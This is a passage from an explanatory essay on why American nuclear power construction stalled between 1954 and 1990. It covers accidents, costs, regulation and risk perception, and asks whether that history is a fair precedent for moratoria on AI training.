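# The stalling of nuclear power as a precedent for AI moratoria

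## What the nuclear comparison claims, and what is needed to judge it

Nuclear power plants turn the heat of splitting atoms into electricity. A Soviet reactor became the first to supply a public grid in 1954, and Britain opened the first full-scale station in 1956. Over the next two decades the rich democracies built reactors quickly, but then most of them nearly stopped. About 20 new reactors came online worldwide each year in the fifteen years before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Five years after the accident, the average had fallen to four, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*.

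Countries differ widely in how much they use nuclear power. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by a research group that works on the future of AI, puts the nuclear share of electricity at 70 percent in France and about 20 percent in the United States, which was building almost no new plants. Italy had closed all its reactors by 1990, and Germany shut its last ones in April 2023.

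Since 2022, this history has come up often in debates about artificial intelligence, mostly about an AI pause, meaning a halt to training AI systems above some level of capability or computing power. People usually cite it as a warning. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* gives the popular version without mentioning AI. It argues that panic after Chernobyl led to nearly 400 fewer reactors than forecasters had projected, that fossil fuels filled the gap, and that the dirtier air killed far more people than the meltdown did. The full argument has four claims.

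- Fear: the public came to fear nuclear power.
- Rules: that fear produced strict regulations and outright bans.
- Cause: the regulations and bans, and not economics, stopped construction.
- Deaths: the fossil fuel that power companies burned instead killed more people than the missing reactors would have.

The argument is that a frightened society could repeat this mistake with AI. It would halt the technology in the name of safety, keep the halt in place after the reasons for it no longer applied, and lose more than it saved.

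Some people draw a more hopeful lesson from the same events. AI Impacts lists among its takeaways that technological development is not inevitable, since political decisions kept reactors out of countries that could have had them. That can encourage people who want to slow AI down even if the deaths claim is false. But both lessons depend on the cause claim. If nuclear power stalled because gas was cheap and demand for electricity was flat, then society did not reject it, and neither side has much of a precedent. Applying either lesson to AI also assumes that AI resembles nuclear power in the respects that matter, which is not one of the four claims.

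Researchers dispute all four claims, and each needs testing against the record. That requires some knowledge of physics and accounting, and a little of medicine.

### How reactors work and how three of them failed

A reactor's fuel is uranium, packed into long thin metal tubes. When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, it splits into lighter elements, releasing heat and more neutrons, which go on to split other nuclei. Control rods absorb neutrons to control the rate of the reaction. Water flowing past the tubes carries the heat away and makes steam, which spins a turbine that drives a generator. From the steam onwards, a nuclear plant works much like a coal plant.

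The danger comes from the fragments left by the splitting, which are radioactive and keep giving off heat after the chain reaction has stopped. Operators therefore have to keep cooling a reactor after they shut it down. If the water stops flowing, the fuel overheats and melts. Three barriers keep the radioactive material from escaping: the metal tubes around the fuel, a thick-walled pressure vessel and, in most designs, a gas-tight containment building.

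Physicists measure releases of radioactive material in becquerels, where one becquerel is one atomic decay per second. For large accidents, they use the petabecquerel, which is a million billion becquerels.

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The control-room instruments showed the valve closed, so the operators cut back the emergency water, and part of the core melted. The two million people around the plant received on average about 1 millirem of radiation, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

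On April 26, 1986, operators at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine were running a poorly designed reactor in an unstable state with its safety systems off. By GreenFacts's account, a power surge then overheated the fuel and caused steam explosions that destroyed the reactor. The accident released about 1,760 petabecquerels of iodine-131 and 85 of caesium-137 into the air, according to *Comparaison entre les principales caractéristiques des conséquences des accidents nucléaires*, a table from ASNR, France's nuclear safety authority.

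According to UNIS Vienna, a United Nations information service, an earthquake and tsunami on March 11, 2011 cut off both outside and on-site power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its six reactors suffered severe core damage. The reactors released about 120 petabecquerels of iodine-131 and 10 of caesium-137 into the air, and much of this drifted over the Pacific.

Chernobyl released roughly fifteen times as much iodine-131 as Fukushima and more than eight times as much caesium-137. Iodine-131 collects in the thyroid gland and decays within weeks, while caesium-137 stays in the soil for decades. Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *BOOKLET to Provide Basic Information Regarding Health Effects of Radiation* (2023) gives as one main reason for the difference that the containments at Fukushima held back most of what the molten fuel released, while Chernobyl's reactor had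 no containment. Doses differed even more widely. ASNR puts the average first-year dose at about 50 millisieverts for Chernobyl evacuees and 0.05 to 6 millisieverts for Fukushima evacuees. The average dose at Three Mile Island was 0.01 millisieverts, though averaged over a much larger population. Americans receive about 3 millisieverts a year from natural sources.

Public fear did not closely follow these differences. AI Impacts points out that people fear nuclear accidents far more than dam failures, the worst of which killed about 200,000 people, and suggests that the link with nuclear weapons explains part of the difference. Others think the fear is sensible. The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* contrasts people who call the fear irrational with the many researchers who consider most plants still far from safe and expect another Chernobyl or Fukushima sooner or later.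 Few people on either side deny that the public was afraid, but they disagree about whether the risk justified that much fear. There have been too few large accidents to settle how likely the next one is.

### Three ways to stop building

Fear can stop a technology in several ways, and people on both sides of the AI debate tend to run them together.

A moratorium is a halt that a government announces as temporary or conditional, such as Germany's three-month suspension after Fukushima. Its exit condition is the event or test that would end it. A phase-out is a law that bans new plants and sets a schedule for closing existing ones, such as the one Germany passed within months of the suspension. In a de facto halt, building remains legal but nobody builds, because of cost, delay or uncertainty. The standard example is the United States after 1978.

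The claim about rules is easy to believe of a phase-out, which a parliament approves with a set date, but harder to establish for a de facto halt, which no one voted for. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes the crippling rules on nuclear power in large part to public outcry. But in its case study, the group says it does not know why the NRC tightened its rules so far. The agency may have had no incentive to see plants built, or activists may have deliberately pushed for costly rules.

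Money may have played a part too. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) found that after Chernobyl, American fossil-fuel companies gave more to congressional campaigns, and their donations became associated with votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions spoke against nuclear power more often, but did not become more interested in other public safety issues. If that is right, the nuclear industry's competitors took advantage of the fear that followed the accident. The rules claim would still hold, but fear would be only part of the explanation.

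### Why a reactor costs so much before it sells anything

Nuclear fuel holds about 10,000 times as much energy as fossil fuel, so a plant needs very little of it. Most of the cost of nuclear power is construction, which makes up 80 percent of the total according to an estimate cited by AI Impacts. AI Impacts also gives the US government's 2022 figures for overnight cost, which is the cost of building a plant excluding interest. Nuclear cost $7,030 per kilowatt of capacity, almost six times the $1,201 for natural gas. Estimates from the investment bank Lazard also reflect the high cost of construction. Power from a new American reactor costs $129 to $198 per megawatt-hour over the plant's life, compared with about $29 for power from an existing reactor.

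Interest then makes slow construction expensive. At the government's price, a one-gigawatt reactor costs $7.0 billion before interest. If the utility borrows at 7 percent and spends the money in equal yearly amounts, it owes about $8.1 billion on opening day after five years of construction, or about $9.7 billion after ten. A gas plant of the same size takes about two years to build, so interest raises its cost only from $1.20 billion to about $1.24 billion. The gas plant's main cost is fuel, which its owner buys while selling the electricity. If demand is lower than expected, the owner can buy less gas, whereas the reactor's owner has already spent the money on construction.

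Delay can therefore stop reactors without a ban, and so can back-fits, which are new requirements that a regulator imposes on a plant already designed, under construction or running. Makarin and colleagues describe regulators who often add requirements after work has begun, causing large cost overruns.

The claim that "regulations, not economics" stalled nuclear power is hard to test because much of regulation's effect comes through higher costs. A utility that cancels a reactor because of its price may be responding to the rules, the market or both. It is more useful to ask how many reactors utilities would have built if the rules had been looser and everything else the same.

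There is evidence that other factors mattered a good deal. In 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016, according to Scientific American. In 2016, 500 would have covered average consumption. The LessWrong post *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) lists over-regulation, competition from gas and stagnant demand as the main obstacles, and describes them as "hard to rank."

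AI Impacts blames the rules for the stalling of nuclear power. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. AI Impacts estimates that at South Korean prices, nuclear electricity in the United States would cost about $60 per megawatt-hour, against $70 to $160 for coal and $40 to $70 for gas. Nuclear would then have been cheaper than coal and about the same price as gas. For the years when coal was the main rival, this strongly supports the claim that the rules caused the stall, but the support is much weaker for the years after American gas became cheap.

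### How coal smoke kills

Burning coal releases soot and ash, along with sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, gases that form more particles in the air. The most harmful particles are narrower than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre, about a thirtieth of the width of a human hair. They get past the nose and throat to the air sacs of the lungs, and the smallest pass into the blood. Over years they keep the lungs and blood vessels inflamed, which damages arteries and makes clots more likely. People who breathe more of them have more heart attacks, strokes, lung cancer and chronic lung disease, and on average they die earlier.

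Death certificates don't list coal smoke as a cause, so epidemiologists have to estimate how many people it kills. They compare death rates in dirtier and cleaner places, allow for differences such as smoking and income, and multiply the excess risk by the number of people exposed. These deaths are real but statistical, meaning nobody can say which people died of the smoke, so they make poor news stories.

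Reactors give off almost none of this pollution, so many critics of nuclear power find the deaths claim the hardest to answer. Scientific American cites a 2010 study by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, which estimated that if coal plants had replaced all 104 American reactors in 2005, the extra pollution would have caused thousands of early deaths a year. Still, the claim depends on which fuel replaced nuclear power, since gas causes far fewer deaths than coal for the same amount of electricity. It also depends on the accidents that the unbuilt reactors might have had. Makarin and colleagues, whose research the Reason article draws on, estimate that the slowdown after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide. They warn readers not to take the figure literally, and they decline to judge whether the slowdown did harm on balance, because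 they could not rigorously quantify the meltdowns avoided. People who repeat the figure often leave out these cautions.

### Taboo and overshoot

People who compare AI to nuclear power rely heavily on two terms, overshoot and taboo. Overshoot is restriction carried so far that it does more harm than it prevents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word in a 2023 interview with UnHerd, where he worried that alarm about AI might end in a permanent ban. A taboo is a rejection that people treat as settled, so they no longer weigh costs and benefits.

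A restriction is an overshoot if it causes more harm than it prevents, counting the harm from whatever people use instead. Each added rule is best judged separately, since a sensible set of rules can contain a few bad ones. After Three Mile Island, for example, the NRC required better training for operators and better instruments in control rooms. These requirements were justified on almost any accounting, because a misleading instrument had just helped to melt a reactor core and the remedy did not require anyone to burn more coal.

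AI Impacts draws on a study by the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, who found that shutting half of Germany's reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. The benefits, less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, were worth $0.2 billion a year. Even without counting the deaths, the benefits would have to be seventeen times larger for the closures to break even. Someone who thinks the closures were justified could argue that the economists badly underestimated the risk of a disaster, but would need to defend a figure at least that much higher. Or they could argue that Germans were entitled to spend money on peace of mind, though that is a better defense of the monetary cost than of the deaths.

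Overshoot concerns a restriction's results and taboo concerns how people think about it, so either can occur without the other. A government can overshoot through an honest mistake about the size of a risk, then correct the mistake when it gets better figures. Correcting it is much harder if the restriction has also become a taboo, because hardly anyone with the power to lift it still looks at the figures.

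## Rapid growth and the first opponents, 1954–1974

American nuclear power began largely as foreign policy. In 1946 Congress gave the federal government a near-monopoly on atomic technology and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run it, with weapons as its main business. In December 1953, after the Soviet Union tested its first hydrogen device, President Eisenhower called for peaceful uses of the atom in his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations. The next year Congress opened the technology to private companies and told the AEC both to promote the new industry and to protect the public from its hazards.

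Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, found that U.S. officials saw no urgent need for nuclear electricity but feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would build reactors first and gain influence abroad. Both were historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work, but they often criticize the older agency.

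Power companies were less eager. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, spoke in 1954 of electricity "too cheap to meter", but the utilities expected high building costs and no quick profit. They also worried about accidents. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and in 1957 a General Electric manager told Congress that the company would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government covered more. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of federal cover. By 1962 the country still had only 14 reactors running or under construction, and none could compete with fossil fuels.

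### The order boom

In 1963 General Electric offered to build the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million. Under this "turnkey" contract, the utility would only have to turn a key to start the plant. General Electric expected to lose money on it but hoped to create a market. Westinghouse, its main rival, copied the offer, and together the two companies lost about $1 billion, according to *Who Killed Nuclear Energy and How to Revive It* (Penney, 2022).

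Utilities had other reasons to buy reactors. Demand for electricity was doubling about every ten years. Larger plants promised cheaper power, and because utilities had linked their grids, one that built too large a plant could sell the surplus to its neighbors. Campaigns against air pollution were also raising the cost of burning coal. Reactors made up 17 percent of the generating capacity that utilities ordered in 1965 and 49 percent in 1967. The yearly figures below come from the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

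| Year | Reactors ordered | Construction permits | Full-power licenses | Reactors operable at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| 1966 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 14 |
| 1967 | 29 | 14 | 3 | 15 |
| 1968 | 16 | 23 | 0 | 13 |
| 1969 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| 1970 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 20 |
| 1971 | 21 | 4 | 2 | 22 |
| 1972 | 38 | 8 | 6 | 27 |
| 1973 | 42 | 14 | 15 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 23 | 15 | 55 |

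Expectations rose with the orders. After the 1973 oil crisis, President Nixon's "Project Independence" called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, according to *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024).

In the late 1960s utilities were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, when the largest they had operated produced about 200. Engineers called this "design by extrapolation". It had worked for coal plants until the mid-1960s, when the largest ones began to prove unreliable.

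The boom also complicates the claim that rules rather than economics stopped construction. AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, argues that utilities would not have taken the risk without capped liability and state regulators who let them charge customers for the plants. Counting "missing" reactors by extending the trend of these years means extending a boom that manufacturers started by selling below cost and that the government insured. Most of the orders, however, came after those early below-cost sales. In 1972 and 1973 utilities ordered 80 reactors and expected to bear the cost themselves, though there was still little evidence of what a large reactor would cost.

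### Fallout and the first cancelled plants

The few polls on nuclear power in the 1950s showed strong public support. The first widespread worry came from bomb tests. American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive fallout far from the test sites, and scientists disagreed in public about how much harm it did. People who had learned to worry about small doses of radiation from fallout then began to worry about small doses from reactors.

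In 1963 New Yorkers protested against a planned reactor at Ravenswood, in the middle of the city. In California, residents fought a plant at Bodega Bay, close to the San Andreas fault. Both utilities gave up, the Californian one in 1964, and Walker and Wellock think the protests played a vital part. People could oppose either plant without fearing nuclear power in general, since many engineers who support reactors also think it is a bad idea to build one beside a major fault or inside New York.

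Environmentalists were at first undecided, because reactors promised cleaner air. They turned against the industry partly because its plants released heated cooling water into rivers and lakes, where it can harm fish. All steam plants do this, but nuclear plants release more of it than coal plants. The AEC replied that the law let it regulate only radiation. It also opposed bills that would have widened its powers unless coal plants had to meet the same conditions. By 1971 most new plants on inland waters had cooling systems, which nearly solved the practical problem, but the AEC had appeared indifferent to it for several years.

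### An agency with two jobs

The AEC's two duties were already in conflict by 1956, when utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build Fermi 1, a reactor on Lake Erie within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a type designed to make more fuel than it uses, and engineers had little experience with it. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported that they could not be sure the reactor would run there without danger to the public. The AEC withheld the report from its oversight committee in Congress and from the governor of Michigan (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025). Strauss had meanwhile agreed to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners voted three to one to grant a "conditional" permit, and one of the majority explained that waiting for proof of safety might delay an important program.

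Congress responded in 1957 by making the safety panel's reports public and requiring a hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked both changes but accepted them because they came in the same bill as the accident insurance it wanted.

The next serious dispute was about larger reactors. Engineers had assumed that if a big pipe broke and the fuel melted for lack of cooling water, the containment building would hold whatever leaked out. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a molten core from one of the new large reactors might break through the building. Public safety therefore depended on the emergency core cooling system, the pumps and pipes that flood the core with water. Nobody had tested such a system at close to full scale, and the AEC had been moving money from those tests to the breeder program.

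In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho ran small trials with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure kept the emergency cooling water away from the core, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the same break that had let out the original coolant. The trials showed that engineers' methods for predicting how real emergency cooling systems would behave were unreliable, though the model differed from a real reactor in many ways and so did not show that real systems would fail.

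The AEC tried to keep the test results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that limited how much heat reactors could generate. When the tests became known, critics called for a moratorium on licensing and the closure of operating plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969, attacked the interim rules as vague, and some scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts.

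The AEC then held hearings to settle the question for all plants at once. They began in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half, producing more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule changed the interim one in small but important ways. The AEC's position on the engineering largely survived, but the testimony hurt its reputation by revealing that its own experts disagreed.

The accident at Three Mile Island later gave each side some support. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the AEC and the industry had concentrated on large pipe breaks rather than small failures like the stuck valve in that accident.

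### What the Calvert Cliffs ruling required

The National Environmental Policy Act took effect on January 1, 1970. It required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions and to publish a detailed statement for each major one. The AEC issued its rules for complying in December 1970. Environmentalists challenged them in court, citing the Calvert Cliffs plant then under construction on Chesapeake Bay. On July 23, 1971, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the AEC on all four disputed points in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission*.

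- **Hearings:** The AEC's licensing boards ignored environmental questions unless somebody raised them. The judges held that the boards must examine these questions in every case, because there will not always be an opponent with the money and knowledge to object.
- **Start date:** The AEC barred such questions, apart from radiation, from any hearing it had announced before March 4, 1971. The judges called a delay of 14 months after the law took effect "shocking", and would not accept a national power shortage as a reason for a blanket exemption.
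- **Other agencies' standards:** If another agency certified that a plant met its water-quality standard, the AEC looked no further. The judges held that a plant can meet every standard and still do more harm than it is worth, so the AEC had to weigh costs against benefits itself.
- **Plants under construction:** Where the AEC had issued a construction permit before the law took effect, it would not consider changes until the plant was finished. The judges replied that by then changes might cost too much to make. They told the AEC to review such plants early, and to consider back-fits and a temporary halt to construction.

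The ruling governed how the AEC reached a decision. It did not forbid any plant, and it left the decision to the AEC unless the result was arbitrary. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) noted that the ruling was also an implicit warning to every other federal agency.

The AEC chose not to appeal. At the start of 1972 it had 65 applications waiting, covering 97 reactors. Davis (2019), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*, describes a 17-month halt in "major licensing actions" that ended in May 1972, and attributes it to the ruling. But the ruling came only ten months before May 1972. A 17-month halt would have begun in December 1970, when the AEC issued the rules that the court later rejected. The government also recorded four construction permits and two full-power licenses in 1971, so the halt was either incomplete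 or shorter than 17 months. The unsettled question of core cooling and an overloaded staff probably explain some of the delay. Between 1965 and 1970 the licensing and inspection workload had grown by about 600 percent and the staff by about 50 percent.

The court's argument about plants under construction is strong, because a review can't change much once much of a plant has been built. The strongest objection to the result is that the extra scrutiny fell more heavily on nuclear plants, which polluted the air less than coal plants. The law covers only federal decisions, and every reactor needs a federal license, while a coal plant could often avoid a full federal review.

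Utilities still kept ordering reactors after the ruling. The AEC and engineering firms had first expected the reviews to add two years to each project, but by 1973 the AEC had cut the average for new construction permits to under ten months. Orders rose from 21 in 1971 to 38 in 1972 and 42 in 1973, the highest number ever. This suggests that stricter environmental review alone could not stop nuclear building, though delay did contribute to the rise in costs after 1974.

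### Radiation rules without a threshold

The AEC's radiation limits came from committees of experts. In 1934 an American committee set a "tolerance dose" for X-ray workers, believing that smaller doses were generally harmless. Genetic experiments then suggested that even small amounts of radiation could damage reproductive cells. In 1946 the National Committee on Radiation Protection replaced "tolerance dose" with "maximum permissible dose" because it could not certify any amount as safe.

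After the fallout dispute, the experts lowered their radiation limits, and the AEC followed in 1961. It allowed workers an average of 5 rem (50 millisieverts) a year and any member of the public 0.5 rem. The average across a large population could not exceed 0.17 rem, a little over half the dose Americans receive from natural sources.

The linear no-threshold model (LNT) makes this caution quantitative by assuming that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, down to zero. The number of extra cancers is then a constant multiplied by the population's total dose, measured in person-rem (one person-rem is one person receiving one rem). The model therefore predicts the same number of extra cancers among a thousand people who receive one rem each as among a million who receive a thousandth of a rem each.

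In 1969, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a laboratory that the AEC funded, estimated that if every American received the permitted population dose, 17,000 more people would get cancer each year. They later raised the figure to 32,000. At 0.17 rem each, 200 million people receive 34 million person-rem, so the lower estimate implies one cancer for every 2,000 person-rem.

The AEC objected that the two had extrapolated from high doses, and that the whole nation could never receive the dose allowed at a plant's fence. Most radiation specialists agreed with the AEC that the real risk was far smaller. In 1968 most plants released less than 3 percent of the radioactivity they were permitted to release in liquids and less than 1 percent in gases. But a linear rule predicts some cancers at any dose above zero, and it would predict 170 a year if everyone received a hundredth of the permitted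 dose.

The case for LNT is that nobody can measure the effect of small doses directly. Suppose 10,000 people each receive one rem. At Gofman and Tamplin's lower rate, the radiation will give five of them cancer. About 2,000 of the group will die of cancer anyway, and chance can easily move that number by 40 in either direction, so a study of that size cannot distinguish a straight line from a safe threshold. The physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the term "trans-science" in 1972 with such problems in mind. The New Atlantis uses it for questions that scientists can ask but cannot settle by science alone. Regulators still have to choose a rule, and a straight line drawn from doses with known effects is simple and probably cautious.

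Penney argues that the linear no-threshold (LNT) model is far too cautious, and repeats a colleague's comparison of it to adding up every cut a person has had and concluding that he has bled to death. Penney also blames the model on the geneticist Hermann Muller and accuses him of suppressing contrary evidence. Muller's conduct does not settle whether the model is right. According to Walker and Wellock, most scientists had given up the idea of a threshold for genetic damage by the early 1940s.

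LNT matters most when a regulator combines it with a duty to keep reducing doses. In 1971 the AEC proposed that plants keep releases "as low as practicable", with design targets about a hundred times stricter than the old limits. The NRC put the rule into effect in 1975, and it became known as ALARA, for "as low as reasonably achievable". If a safe threshold existed, a regulator could stop once every dose was below it. Under LNT, each further cut is calculated to prevent some cancers, however low the dose already is. Regulators therefore have to decide which cuts are "reasonably" achievable, and in practice they decide by cost.

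That works only if someone sets a price on avoided radiation exposure. The NRC's 1975 rule set one for equipment that reduces a plant's releases, at $1,000 for each person-rem avoided. At one cancer per 2,000 person-rem, that comes to $2 million per cancer prevented, a high price for the time. Where no price applies, a company that can afford another filter has no clear ground for refusing to install it. Neither the rule nor the price included the harm from the coal that a utility might burn if reactors became too expensive, so a regulator could follow ALARA faithfully and still require too much.

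ALARA's defenders can point out that when nobody knows how harmful small doses are, cheap reductions are worth making. Most plants already released so little that they needed few changes to meet the 1971 targets, at least for gases. Many rules added to the cost of reactors, so Penney's claim that ALARA makes it nearly impossible to build one attributes too much to a single rule. The core-cooling rules, for example, aimed to prevent meltdowns, and the AEC would have needed them even if everyone had agreed on a safe dose. The argument over LNT and ALARA has revived with recent attempts to start building reactors again.

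### Why the public and the experts disagreed

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began asking people to judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including cars, handguns, surgery and nuclear power. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) reported that members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30, while experts in risk assessment ranked it twentieth. But the experts ranked medical X-rays seventh, and the League members ranked them twenty-second.

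To find out why, the researchers asked people to rate each hazard on scales such as whether people choose the risk, whether they can control it and how new it is. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers combined them into two factors. A hazard scores high on "dread" if people see it as uncontrollable, possibly catastrophic, fatal and unfairly shared. It scores high on "unknown" if it is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. Nuclear power was near the extreme on both. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, an article on a later study of some 90 hazards, pointed out that cars evoked few of these concerns although they kill far more people each year.

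The experts mostly ranked risks by expected deaths per year, while the public ranked them by dread. The public's ranking was partly reasonable, since a yearly average does not distinguish a technology that kills a few people every year from one that may kill thousands in a single accident. It is also reasonable to object more to a risk that other people impose.

But people did not apply these standards evenly. In the same research, they judged non-nuclear electric power to be more voluntary, more familiar and less likely to kill than nuclear power, even though people do not choose to breathe coal smoke and its effects are delayed and hard to see. They may have been thinking of electric shocks rather than smokestacks, which would help to explain why deaths from coal drew so little attention.

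*The perception gap* (2012), a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on the same disagreement, lists trust in the people who manage a technology and personal benefit from it among the reasons people accept its risks. A patient who has an X-ray usually trusts the doctor and wants the diagnosis. The AEC had given people less reason to trust it. Slovic's surveys came after a decade of public fights over reactors, so they cannot show whether dread caused the opposition or resulted from the fights.

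The argument that the distrust was reasonable rests on the AEC's secrecy. People who cannot check a safety calculation have to judge whoever made it. The AEC had a duty to promote reactors, and it had hidden unwelcome findings about Fermi 1 and core cooling. According to Penney, it also covered up a 1955 meltdown at an experimental reactor in Idaho. In 1970 it announced that it would bury the most radioactive waste in a Kansas salt mine without properly studying the geology, and it had to abandon the site in 1972. Penney wants far more nuclear power but blames much of its decline on the industry and the AEC. One student who heard an AEC critic debate a radiation expert thought the expert sounded good, but would not believe him because he worked for the government.

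This is good reason to doubt what the AEC said about accidents. It is much weaker evidence that plants were killing people in normal operation, because most radiation specialists rejected that claim. It also leaves out the AEC's regulatory staff, who imposed many requirements that the industry fought.

Critics and much of the industry wanted, for different reasons, to separate the AEC's two jobs. After the oil embargo began in 1973, Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could focus on licensing and, he hoped, work faster. Congress split the AEC in 1974, giving research and development to one agency and regulation to the NRC, which opened in January 1975.

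The disputes continued after the split, which suggests that the conflict of interest was not the main source of opposition. Opponents were not yet a majority. Walker and Wellock cite a survey in which opponents of new reactors first outnumbered supporters after Three Mile Island, in 1979. But by 1974 they already had less need of a majority, because the law gave them a public hearing on every reactor and the courts had shown that they would enforce the environmental rules.

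## Why American reactor orders stopped, 1974–1990

According to the Energy Information Administration's annual figures, American utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973 and four in 1975. They ordered two in 1978 and none over the next quarter of a century.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled | Construction permits | Full-power licenses | Operable at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
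| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 | 15 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 2 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 4 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 4 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 75 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 4 | 78 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 81 |
| 1984 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 87 |
| 1985 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 96 |
| 1986 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 101 |
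| 1987 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 107 |
| 1988 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 109 |
| 1989 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 111 |
| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 112 |

When the Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979, reactor orders had been negligible for four years. By the end of 1978, utilities had cancelled 53 of the 124 reactors they eventually gave up. Hultman and Koomey (2013) similarly put the share of cancellations that came before the accident at 40 percent. According to Koomey and Hultman's essay *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, including all 41 ordered from 1974 to 1978.

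The turn came in the second half of 1974, when utilities postponed about half of their nuclear projects, some 70 reactors, and cancelled nine units. A federal industry report from that year, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, attributed the delays and cancellations to "worsening financial conditions" and lower forecasts of electricity demand. Regulators were still approving reactors. From 1975 to 1978 they issued 46 construction permits, while utilities placed only 13 orders.

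The halt in decisions to start new plants took more than a decade to show up in the supply of electricity, because reactors already under way kept opening. The NRC issued 49 full-power licenses between 1980 and 1990, and the nuclear share of American electricity rose from 12.5 percent in 1978 to 19 percent in 1990.

### What the accident changed

The NRC issued no operating licenses in 1979. In 1980 it issued five for low-power testing and two for full power. The agency ended this short moratorium once it had drawn up a list of new requirements.

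Construction permits stopped mainly because utilities had stopped ordering reactors that would need them. The NRC's *Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Licensing History 1955–2024* lists two construction permits in 1979 and no further permission to build until 2012. Poberejsky and Gex conflate orders with permits when they write that the government issued no licenses for new plants over the next 30 years, which makes a de facto halt look like a government ban. Because nobody had declared the halt, there were no set conditions for ending it.

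The politics shifted quickly after the Three Mile Island accident. Poberejsky and Gex recount that President Carter was still asking for faster licensing in March 1979 but by April was calling nuclear power a "last resort". The commission he appointed to study the accident called for abolishing the NRC and delaying new operating licenses.

The new requirements went beyond the training and the instruments that had failed at Three Mile Island. In 1980 the NRC made a full-power license conditional on an adequate emergency plan for the area within about ten miles of a plant. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports that the agency also demanded more documents to prove that builders had followed safe practices, and that companies set up quality assurance programs in response. Inspectors now worked permanently at the building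 sites. Koomey suggests that the agency may also have begun to enforce its older rules more strictly. If so, some of the costs that people blame on the reaction to the accident came from complying with rules that builders had been neglecting.

Public support fell too. In CBS News polls, approval of building more nuclear plants dropped from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in April 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident, and to 34 percent in 1986, after Chernobyl. Ten years after Three Mile Island, a report by GAO, the office that audits the federal government for Congress, still gave strong public opposition, along with cost, as a reason for not ordering a nuclear plant.

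Reactor orders collapsed before general opinion turned against nuclear power, which makes it harder to attribute the collapse to public fear. In 1977 more than two thirds of Americans approved of new plants, but utilities ordered only four. Opponents may still have contributed, because they could slow a plant through hearings and lawsuits without majority support.

### How a new rule became a larger bill

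The regulatory ratchet is the tendency of safety requirements to pile up because regulators often add them and seldom remove them. A regulator who drops a rule shortly before an accident will take the blame, but nobody blames a regulator when a utility never orders a reactor.

New regulations make future plants more expensive, but they do much more harm to plants that are half built. In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables, and the fire disabled safety equipment along with its backups. The NRC then began requiring plants to separate the cables of backup systems or put fire barriers between them. The rule was sensible, and it cost little to follow in a plant that was still being designed.

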